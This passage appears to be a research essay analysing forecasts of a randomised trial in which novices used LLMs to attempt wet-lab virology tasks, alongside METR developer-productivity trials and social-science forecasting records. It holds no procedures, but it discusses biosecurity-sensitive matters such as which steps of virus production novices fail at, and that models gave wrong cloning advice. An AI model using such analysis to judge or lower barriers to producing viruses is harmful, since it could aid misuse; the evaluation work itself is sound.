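independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 12 questions are worth 3.8 independent questions. With 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and with 0.8 only 1.2. Nobody has published the real correlation. Adding questions hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions about this trial would be worth less than two questions about unrelated trials.

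Adding forecasters does not solve the problem either, because all 77 predicted the same event. If the trial's result was a fluke, perhaps because the recruits were unusually clumsy, all the forecasters would look overconfident.

The number of trials needed to detect overconfidence depends on how severe it is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent range for one outcome in each of several unrelated trials. The table shows roughly how many trials would give an 80 percent chance of detecting overconfidence with a one-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold.

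| How often the 80 percent ranges really contain the result | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 17 |
| 65% of the time | about 50 |
| 70% of the time | about 110 |

Even the seventeen trials in the first row would cost about $32 million at the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million each, and the models would change many times before the last trial finished. Cheaper written studies could supply more questions. Trials in education or medicine could too, but a forecaster who is well calibrated about teaching methods may not be well calibrated about novices in a laboratory.

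A single trial can reveal extreme overconfidence. This result alone would be strong evidence against the judgment of any forecaster who gave less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to a success rate as low as 5 percent in the LLM arm. Identifying such forecasters requires the unpublished quantiles, which would also show whether the superforecasters scored better because their medians were lower or their ranges were wider.

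## Why the predictions were too high

Forecasters could overestimate success in the LLM arm by expecting too much of novices, LLMs, or both. The table splits each median forecast's error into these parts, this time as multiples rather than percentage points. It uses the trial's pooled risk ratio for the core tasks, 1.32, as the best estimate of how much LLMs really help. Since 6.6 percent of the internet arm completed all three core tasks, that ratio implies that 8.7 percent of the LLM arm should have done so. Only 5.2 percent did, lower by a factor of 1.67. A result that low would occur by chance about one time in five, so the table counts this factor as bad luck.

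| Forecast | Overestimate of novices | Overestimate of LLMs' help | Bad luck | Total for the LLM arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
| All forecasters | 1.82 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Trial designers | 2.86 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 7.8 |
| Virologists | 4.56 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 7.7 |

The total is the product of the other three factors. Across all forecasters, the two errors were about the same size.

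Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate treatment effects, so some of the error about LLMs may have nothing to do with biology.

### Three successes instead of one

The typical forecaster must have overestimated the success rate of at least one individual task. Nobody can complete all three tasks without completing the hardest one, so the joint rate can't be higher than the lowest task rate. In the LLM arm, the lowest was 15.6 percent, for molecular cloning. Every group's median forecast for all three tasks was higher than that, even the superforecasters' 16.2 percent. People often overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, but this can't be the main explanation here, because forecasters who made only that mistake would have judged each task correctly.

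Multiplying the task rates, which is the obvious way to allow for three tasks, gives an answer that is too low. In the LLM arm, 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 is about 0.02, or one or two people out of 77, and four succeeded. In the internet arm the product is about 0.012, or one person out of 76, and five succeeded. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. That is true only if each rate after the first is the rate among people who have already passed the earlier tasks:

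| | Internet arm | LLM arm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Of those, produced the virus | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| Of those, also succeeded at cloning | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

In the internet arm, 18 percent of all participants succeeded at cloning, compared with 56 percent of those who had produced the virus. The groups in the last row are too small for the difference between the arms to mean much.

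The virologists may still have neglected the requirement to complete all three tasks. Their median forecasts for all three were 30 percent in the internet arm and 40 percent in the LLM arm, close to the average success rates for a single core task, which were 29 and 34 percent. They would have given roughly these forecasts if they had pictured one typical task. They could also have reached them by overestimating success on every task. Telling the two explanations apart would require their forecasts for the separate tasks, which Parry and colleagues do not give.

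Lack of time is a better explanation for the error about novices. Participants could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which left the median participant about a week for the virus in the internet arm and about three weeks in the LLM arm. A forecaster who imagined eight weeks for each task would have expected too many successes in both arms. Nobody knows how many more participants would have finished in, say, six months, but having to do the tasks in sequence must have kept some of them from finishing.

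Dropouts explain very little of the overestimate. The researchers counted people who left early as failures, and forecasters might have overlooked this. But among the 64 people in each arm who followed the protocol, the success rates were still only 7.8 percent with the internet and 6.3 percent with LLMs.

### Good scores on written tests

OpenAI's o3 was one of the models in the trial. By early 2025, it was outperforming 94 percent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Someone who knew this score could reasonably have expected o3 to help a beginner a great deal. Such scores may have influenced the forecasts, but this is a guess because the forecasters' reasons are unpublished.

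Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in these tests, using the correct technical terms. The experts have therefore already done much of the work that a novice would have to do. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, describe them, and judge whether the answer makes sense. A beginner may spend a week following a bad suggestion that an expert can spot and ask about again.

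Newer tests give the model more of this work, and the scores are much lower. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. It gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, without saying which parts mattered, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. With a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent may lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Even so, these models, which are more than a year newer than those in the trial, still had trouble working out what was relevant.

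OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly criticizes older tests for using charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A photograph of a novice's failing cells is closer to this everyday evidence than to a published image.

Participants' use of the models is a more direct test of the idea that novices could not get good advice from them. The LLM arm used the models often, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. But use varied widely, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). Forty percent of participants never uploaded an image, which METR mentions as a sign that they may have missed a useful way to troubleshoot.

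The share of participants who never uploaded an image is probably lower than 40 percent. Hong and colleagues could count images uploaded to ChatGPT and Gemini but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so anyone who sent images only to Claude would be counted as never having sent one. It is also unclear whether images helped, because participants who uploaded more of them were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

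Heavier use in general did not predict success at cell culture either, the only task at which enough people succeeded for the researchers to test this. Hong and colleagues take the result as evidence against a simple relationship between more use and better results. This evidence is weak. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use might have been harmful, useless or very helpful. People also choose how much to ask, and someone whose cells keep dying will send more questions than someone whose cells are thriving, which would hide a real benefit. A future trial could settle this by randomly giving some participants longer training in using LLMs than the four hours that everyone received.

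Novices' success with LLMs elsewhere is another reason to doubt that prompting was the whole problem. In the computer-based study that found a large gain, participants also had to ask their own questions and judge the answers, yet they were about three and a half times as accurate as the internet group. Difficulty in using the models can explain why the benefit falls short of the models' own test scores, but not why it was so much smaller in a laboratory than on computer-based tasks.

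Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the LLM arm came to think the models were helping them less than they had believed, while participants in the internet arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. By the end, the internet arm knew how hard the tasks were but still overestimated how much LLMs would help, as the forecasters had, so familiarity with the work is not enough to prevent this mistake. These opinions do not measure uplift, though, because participants could not see how they would have done in the other arm. The LLM arm, for example, lost confidence in the models even though it was succeeding at cell culture sooner.

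### Hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as a feel for when cells look unhealthy. If it is the main obstacle, most novices will fail and no chatbot will help them much, which would explain both errors. Romero-Severson and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill rather than knowledge.

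Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, make the opposing case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers abilities that vary widely in difficulty. By their estimate, people learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognize a common failure, takes weeks to months by the same estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They agree that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think that the basic skills are not, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience.

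Part of their evidence is that many people already have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that the skills are learnable, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly someone learns them alone, because most students have teachers and the trial's participants had none.

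The trial is better evidence, and on the most manual tasks it supports Jia and colleagues. About four in five participants passed the pipetting test, and the median participant did so within about three days in the internet arm and two in the LLM arm. More than half of the internet arm then succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had said that people traditionally learn this task from a mentor, because it requires sterile handling and judging the condition of the cells.

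Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months. The trial's 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, so the failures are also roughly what their estimates would imply. However, they published the estimates after the trial, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

The virologists may have expected so much of novices because the beginners they meet are mostly students with someone nearby to correct them. If supervision cuts the time needed for a basic technique from weeks to days, a virologist who forgot that the study's novices were unsupervised would forecast far too high in both arms but still get the ratio between them about right. The virologists' median forecasts fit this pattern, though nobody has tested this explanation.

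In the survey, both arms named YouTube most often as a helpful resource. This fits the tacit-knowledge view, since watching someone handle a flask may teach what a written description cannot, but it doesn't show that YouTube was more helpful than LLMs as a whole. Hong and colleagues compared YouTube with each LLM separately, so participants who liked LLMs could split their answers among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while YouTube had no serious competitor for video. The usage records don't show a clear difference either. An increase of one standard deviation in YouTube searches was associated with 1.45 times the odds of success at cell culture, almost the same as the 1.39 for LLM use, and neither result was significant.

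The strongest evidence against a purely manual barrier is where the LLMs helped. If text can replace knowledge but not skill, LLMs should be most useful for the parts of the work that people do at a computer and least useful for handling cells. The designers' planning assumptions followed this pattern, with the largest gain in cloning, and the results did not:

| Core task | Gain the designers assumed (points) | Gain observed | 95% interval |
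|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 5 | 14 | −2 to 28 |
| Molecular cloning | 27 | −3 | −15 to 9 |
| Virus production | 21 | 6 | −5 to 18 |

Even the top of the interval for the observed gain in cloning is only a third of the gain the designers had assumed. Hong and colleagues found that participants easily obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning.

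### Wrong advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a detailed analysis of this problem, based on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the LLMs. They focused on the planning stage of cloning, in which participants chose materials from a supplied set and a method for combining them. This stage requires no manual skill, so an LLM could in principle do all of it.

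Under the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials had the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at cloning, so the other 44 seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill. Because many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. This left 29 people with an approach that could have worked, of whom 12, or 41 percent, succeeded. The success rate among people with the right materials under the original coding was 21 percent.

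The change makes the hands-on barrier look much lower, but 41 percent is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. People who used the wrong materials might have failed in the laboratory anyway. They may also have been less able on average than the people who planned correctly, and so less likely to succeed even with a correct plan. With only 29 people, the uncertainty from chance alone spans about 26 to 59 percent.

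Coding people by their last attempt can also misclassify failures. Someone who started with the right materials but made a mistake by hand might have blamed the plan and switched to the wrong materials. The recoding would count that person as a planning failure. The 12 who succeeded presumably did so on their last attempt, so the rule can move failures out of the hands-on stage but not successes, which raises the 41 percent. Recording the first attempt as well would show how often failures were moved this way.

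Rodriguez and colleagues also chose the new rule after the results were public, so they already knew how many people had succeeded. They had good reason to replace the old coding, but other reasonable rules might have given a number between 29 and 56. SecureBio had argued publicly against the tacit-knowledge barrier nine days earlier, and Mak helped write both pieces. The coding would be more convincing if someone with no position in the dispute repeated it, preferably without knowing who succeeded.

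The recoding covers only the LLM arm, so it doesn't show whether wrong plans were just as common in the internet arm, which would mean the models failed to solve a problem both groups had, or far less common, which would mean the models misled people. Hong and colleagues report that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relies on the coding that Rodriguez and colleagues rejected. Some participants may also have planned badly without asking an LLM, or after ignoring good advice, so the 31 failed plans can't be treated as a count of the models' errors.

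Wrong advice explains only part of the forecasting error, even on the most generous assumptions. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning instead of 12. The designers' assumptions implied about 66, so correct advice at this stage would have closed about a quarter of the gap. Only 14 people in the LLM arm produced the virus, so even perfect cloning could not have raised the joint success rate, the main outcome, above 18 percent unless it also freed time for virus production. The median forecast was 27 percent.

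Wrong advice could explain more of the error in the predicted benefit of LLMs than in the predicted success rates. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning completed all three core tasks. If 25 people in the LLM arm had succeeded at cloning and a third of them had completed all three tasks, the arm would have had about eight full successes, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.6 instead of 0.79. The forecasters' implied ratio of 2.25 would then look only somewhat too high, but their predicted success rates would still look far too high.

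Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of mid-2025 models with that of 2026 models. The newer models avoid several of the serious mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. If this is right, two of the obstacles in the trial have shrunk, since a novice needs less skill at prompting to get a correct answer. However, the comparison covered only the advice, which a novice still has to carry out by hand within the same time limit.

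### The cost in statistical power

The trial's designers were too optimistic in the same way as the forecasters, so they made the trial too small. They aimed for 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of a significant result if their planning assumptions were right. Those assumptions imply an odds ratio of about 2.9.

Each error about the trial reduced its power. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the success rate seen in the internet arm, the trial had 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Overrating novices therefore lowered power by about 17 percentage points, even if LLMs had helped as much as the designers assumed. Power falls to 36 percent for an odds ratio of 2, so overrating LLMs may have lowered it more. If the pooled estimate is right and the true risk ratio is 1.32, the usual approximation gives the trial only about a one-in-eight chance of a significant result.

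The low success rate was a large part of why the trial was unlikely to detect an effect on the joint outcome. By the same approximation, the trial had about a 66 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds for cell culture, where 55 percent of the internet arm succeeded. For the joint outcome, the chance was 36 percent with the same number of participants and the same effect size, but a lower starting rate.

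More participants would have helped, but the numbers rise quickly:

| True effect on completing all three tasks | Success rates | People needed per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| As the designers assumed | 18.8% and 40.4% | about 75 |
| Odds ratio of 2 | 6.6% and 12.3% | about 440 |
| Pooled estimate | 6.6% and 8.7% | about 2,700 |

METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so 440 people per arm might not cost six times as much. But those participants would need laboratory space for eight weeks, and 2,700 per arm is infeasible. To detect a modest effect, researchers would do better to give participants more time, or to make the main outcome a measure of how far each person gets, than to recruit thousands of people.

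Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline. A pilot would not need to be very large to catch an error of this size. If 30 novices had tried the three tasks with only the internet, about two would have succeeded at the rate the trial later found. If the assumed 18.8 percent had been right, the chance of two or fewer successes would have been only about 6 percent. But the pilot would have to last as long as the trial, because much of what it must measure is how many participants run out of time.

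## How forecasts of other AI tests and trials turned out

Forecasters expected too much of novices using LLMs in the wet lab, but they have usually underestimated what AI models can do alone. This may be a general pattern, in which case anyone forecasting the next uplift study could correct for it. There is a fair amount of evidence that people underestimate the models, but the evidence that they overestimate what someone using one will achieve comes from very few trials.

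### Tests of models alone

In a survey on AI and epidemics published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and generalist forecasters thirteen scenarios. In each one, a test in the first quarter of 2026 showed that LLMs had gained a certain capability. Respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 under each scenario and predicted when LLMs would gain each capability.

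In one scenario, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on troubleshooting virology experiments. This was among the capabilities that raised the median expert's estimate of yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. The generalists gave similar figures.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most experts expected LLMs to reach the capabilities they were asked about between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected an LLM to match the best team of virologists on a virology test after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how well virologists do on the test, and the results showed that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median respondent expected. LLMs had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance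 on long written questions about biological threats.

Some of the error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The institute measured the teams' performance only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to predict both how well the virologists would do and how fast models would improve. Anyone who overestimated the virologists would have put the date too late, even if they had predicted o3's score exactly.

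The two risk figures also show how unlikely an early success seemed. If *p* is the chance that a model matches the best team by early 2026, and *x* is the risk if none does, then 1.5*p* + *x*(1 − *p*) = 0.3. Since *x* can't be negative, *p* is at most 20 percent. For someone who put *x* at 0.2 percent, *p* would be about 8 percent. (These are group medians, which need not fit together as exactly as one person's forecasts should.)

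The rise to 1.5 percent reflects more than the effect of a better virology assistant. A forecaster who expects the capability after 2030, but has to assume it exists by early 2026, should also assume that AI in general is improving faster than expected. In that case, models might be able to do much more than pass this test by 2028.

The experts also considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Oddly, 1.25 percent is slightly lower than the 1.5 percent they gave for a high score on a written test, perhaps because a model that good might also help skilled attackers. Still, the experts evidently did not treat the test score as a weak substitute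 for success in the laboratory. The result of Active Site's trial, which gave novices o3 itself along with other models, suggests that they should have.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI more broadly. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that then happened:

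| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups were still badly surprised. If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would put the chance of all four happening at about one in 30,000. The results were closely related, since all depended on how fast AI improved, but the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. The superforecasters gave that result about a one-in-43 chance, and the experts gave it about one in 12.

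Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and the crowd on the website Metaculus did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Both the experiment and the tournament included the MATH benchmark, so one result only partly confirms the other.

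A more recent forecast is harder to judge. The median expert on the panel run by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The experts had called this likely, so they were not wrong, but they probably did not expect it so soon. A 60 percent chance over fifteen years is only about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same each year, and most of them presumably thought the later years more likely.

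### Experienced developers with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI assistance in a very different kind of work, software development. Becker and Rush led the trial for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI, and each programmer worked both with and without it. The trial measured how long each task took.

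| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the result runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so every forecast was far outside it, as was the developers' estimate after they had done the work. The developers judged their own tasks reasonably well in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

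Becker and colleagues gave the experts a detailed description of the study and paid them for accuracy. Each expert predicted the ratio of time without AI to time with AI, and most could earn up to $50 by the formula

max(0, $50 × (1 − (result − guess)²)).

The actual ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. Predicting the machine-learning experts' figure of about 1.61 would have earned about $20, while predicting no effect would have earned almost $49. The formula isn't strictly proper, because the penalty stops growing once the error exceeds 1, but that hardly matters for guesses in this range. The experts were badly wrong even though they had been well briefed and were paid for accuracy.

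The experts may have carried over results from simpler work. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier studies of programmers on artificial tasks, which found speedups of 21 and 56 percent, and the experts' forecasts fall almost exactly halfway between the two. Artificial tasks need little knowledge of an existing project. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Wet-lab novices have no such expertise, so forecasters probably overestimated AI's benefit in the two trials for partly different reasons.

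The developers were free not to use the AI tools, so they could have avoided the slowdown. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism about AI among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. The others include the models' unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of suggestions) and the unwritten knowledge that a large project requires.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

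METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred others. It is now considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI.

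*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some evidence of how those missing tasks would have affected the result. The speedup was 6 percent across all tasks, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers can apparently predict to some extent which tasks AI will speed up, even when they overestimate by how much. If the tasks they held back were mostly of this kind, the experiment missed the ones with the largest gains.

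The original group's forecast of 24 percent less time may therefore have come true later, since it is well inside the interval for the returning developers. The experts' forecasts of 38 and 39 percent are at the edge of that interval. Self-reports suggest even larger gains, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust them. In May 2026 METR published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they remembered how much perceived and measured effects had differed before.

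### Experiments without AI

People overestimate the effects of many treatments unrelated to AI. *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), by DellaVigna and Vivalt, analyzes all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. The platform reports that these projects drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Results were available for 66 of the projects, which account for about 34,000 of the forecasts, according to DellaVigna and Vivalt's invitation to predict the paper's findings.

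On average, forecasters overestimated the treatment effects, but the average forecast for a project was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Suppose forecasters predict gains of 10, 20 and 30 points from three treatments, and the real gains are 2, 4 and 6. They ranked the treatments correctly, but predicting zero for each one would have been more accurate.

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) found signs of the same problem in 104 papers with forecasts. Results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they differed significantly from zero, which suggests that zero is not a bad prediction of an effect.

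Evans and colleagues also give an example in which experts missed a real effect. Researchers handed in supposedly lost wallets around the world and counted how many people returned them. Economists expected people to return 69 percent of wallets without money and 66 percent of those containing $94. The actual rates were 39 and 66 percent. Because the economists greatly overestimated the rate for wallets without money, they predicted that adding money would slightly lower the return rate, when it actually raised it by 27 points. The virologists had also overestimated the control group.

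DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts towards smaller effects and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. The uplift forecast for the wet-lab trial would have had to shrink by more than half to be compatible with the result. Forecasters couldn't have calculated the right amount of shrinkage from METR's result, which was published the month before Active Site approached the institute. METR found a slowdown where a speedup had been forecast, and shrinking a forecast doesn't reverse its direction.

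AI models can now make such forecasts themselves. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra predicted 862 results from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. Actual effects rose by 0.86 points for each point of predicted effect, so the model still exaggerated the differences between treatments by about a sixth.

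In economics, where many similar trials exist, the model in Vivalt's study was much more accurate than predicting zero effect. Vivalt mainly compared the model with simple rules like this one rather than with human forecasters, so the study doesn't show how much better it is than a panel of experts. Forecasts also tended to be better when study plans were longer. An uplift trial has few predecessors to learn from, but its organizers could get a model's forecast at almost no cost before the first session, and a detailed plan would probably help.

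### Whether the pattern holds

All the evidence on models alone points in the expected direction, but it comes from one period of unusually fast progress, and some of it uses the same benchmarks. Two trials of people using AI have published advance forecasts, the wet-lab trial and METR's first developer trial. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in both. If they were equally likely to guess too high or too low, they would guess too high in both trials one time in four.

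Forecasters also overestimate effects in social-science experiments, so the errors in the wet-lab and developer forecasts may reflect only the usual optimism about treatments, rather than a mistake specific to AI. Finding out would require comparing the size of the overestimate in AI trials with that in other trials of similar design, which would take many more than two AI trials.

The two kinds of forecast also differ in timing. Benchmark forecasts are usually about how good models will be in some later year, so anyone who underestimates the speed of progress will guess too low, whereas trial forecasts are about what people can do with current models. Someone could therefore underestimate future models and overestimate the help current ones give, without having any particular view about how well people work with AI. METR's second experiment fits this explanation fairly well, since the gain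 that developers expected in early 2025 had become plausible by the end of that year. A cleaner test would be to have the same forecasters predict, on the same day, a model's score on a written test and the success rate of novices who use that model.

The trials that have forecasts are also not a random sample. Active Site asked for forecasts when its trial was nearly over, and METR collected them to compare its result with expectations. Evans and colleagues caution that people who commission forecasts may have strategic incentives. A research team whose result contradicts the experts' forecasts has a more interesting paper, and so has a reason to publicize those forecasts.

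The selection of studies could easily have produced the pattern. If the machine-learning experts' 38 percent had been a forecast of the two earlier programming studies, it would have been too high for one and too low for the other. Forecasters might have underestimated the result of the computer-based study in which novices became far more accurate with LLMs, but no advance forecasts of it appear to exist. The social-science record is also incomplete, since a third of the platform's projects had no results. If null results take longer to appear, the true average overestimate is larger than the one DellaVigna and Vivalt measured.

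### Subject knowledge and accuracy

Virologists were the least accurate group in the wet-lab survey, which is roughly consistent with other evidence. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a project's own field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some individuals did consistently well across unrelated studies, so there does seem to be a skill at forecasting results, though it doesn't come from knowing the field. Economists and machine-learning researchers made nearly the same mistake in forecasting METR's trial, although they know very different things about programming with AI.

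The tournament is the best evidence that subject knowledge can help, at least on some questions. Overall, the Forecasting Research Institute found only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, but this near-equality hides opposite results in different fields. The table adds the wet-lab medians from Parry and colleagues:

| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Outcome |
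|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI reaching Olympiad gold when it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Novices with LLMs completing all three core tasks | 16.2% | 40% | 5.2% |

In every row, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI benchmarks, where progress was fast, and less accurate about the other three. Experts may work on a technology because they believe in it, or they may know about advances that generalists haven't heard of, and either would explain this pattern. The pattern also suggests that the superforecasters' success with the wet-lab trial came partly from a general habit of expecting little change, which made their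 forecasts for mathematics tests less accurate.

Comparisons with two simple rules support that reading. Individual tournament participants, both experts and superforecasters, did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For a trial, the equivalent rule is to predict no effect. That prediction would have beaten every group's median forecast in the wet-lab trial and every group's forecast in METR's trial, but it would have done badly on the computer-based biology study.

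Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over relying on any one person. But the median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes, as happened in both AI trials.

Franzoni and Stanaj are running, or have recently finished, an experiment on whether knowing a topic closely improves forecasts. They note that funding agencies routinely choose reviewers with this knowledge, although earlier forecasting research finds little or no advantage in it. Much of that research concerns politics and finance, where it is hard to measure what someone knows. Biomedical researchers publish enough for an LLM to compare each reviewer's papers with the topic, so this trial should give a fairer test. It won't settle whether virologists can predict how novices will perform, because knowing a virus is different from knowing how beginners fail. Someone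 who has taught many first-year laboratory classes might forecast an uplift trial better than either group in the survey.

Forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve soon is also a poor guide to whose predictions about catastrophes to trust. The institute compared tournament participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero.

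## How the result changed forecasts of risk and of later trials

Most forecasters had expected novices with LLMs to do far better than they did, but the result barely changed their estimates of catastrophic risk. Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters took it again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

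### What counts as an outbreak

Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" covers accidents, such as a laboratory leak, as well as deliberate releases.

A trial of novices therefore bears on only part of the forecast, and a forecaster could accept its result completely and still have good reason to change very little. A leak from a government laboratory would count, and that risk does not depend on whether a novice with a chatbot can grow cells. Anyone planning an attack in 2028 would also have models about three years newer than those in the trial.

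The forecasters' initial estimates also varied widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The median's fall of a tenth of a percentage point is small compared with that disagreement.

### Who changed their estimates

Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 150. The downward shift is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The median is the 33rd of the 65 answers when ranked by size, and people tend to give round numbers, so a few small changes near the middle can move it from 0.3 to 0.2.

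Parry and colleagues also give two different medians for the original 77 forecasters, 0.3 percent in the main text and 0.2 percent in a footnote. According to the footnote, 0.3 percent was the original median of the 65 who later returned. If the footnote is right, leaving out the other 12 raised the median by as much as the trial's result lowered it.

The people who had predicted the trial best were just as likely to lower their estimates as everyone else. Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters did so, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40 percent of each group. This is odd if surprise caused the changes, since the accurate forecasters had less to be surprised about. Part of the explanation may be that ten of the 15 were superforecasters, who as a group had also overestimated how well the LLM arm would do. Many people may also have changed their estimates for reasons other than the trial.

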